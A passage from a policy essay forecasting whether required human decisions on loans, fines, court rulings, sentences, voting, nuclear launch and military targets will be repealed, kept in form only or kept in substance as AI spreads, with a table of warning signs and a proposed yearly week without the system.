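Legislatures are most likely to openly repeal the requirement for a human decision on loans, small fines and simple claims, because there are so many of these cases and a human rehearing can be offered instead. Voting and ordering a nuclear launch are the most likely to remain human decisions in substance, since voters and presidents would have to give up their own power, though machines may increasingly shape what a president believes is happening. Court rulings and prison sentences are the most likely to become human decisions in form only, because constitutions and public opinion protect them from repeal but don't give judges more time to decide cases. Human approval of military targets could also become a formality in armies that require it, or disappear quickly in a war between equally strong opponents.

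These forecasts could easily be wrong. The signs in the table are more useful for checking them than changes to a rule's text or override rates. A broad exception can remove most of a rule's effect, and override rates are hard to interpret on their own.

| Sign | Repeal | Form only | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions the rule covers | Few or none | Most | Most |
| Staff when caseloads grow | Fall or move to appeals | Stay the same or fall | Grow, or the office limits its caseload |
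| Errors planted by auditors | Reach the public unless software finds them | Mostly get past the official | Officials catch most of them |
| New officials' training | Running the system | Reviewing its output | Deciding cases unaided as well |
| A week without the system | Decisions stop | Decisions nearly stop | Officials continue, more slowly |

Most offices could easily run the last test. A court or benefit agency could switch off its AI for a week each year and have officials decide ordinary cases without it. The officials would also get practice, and managers would learn how many people they need for the reservation to hold. An army could do the same in an exercise, though it would want to keep the result from its rivals.
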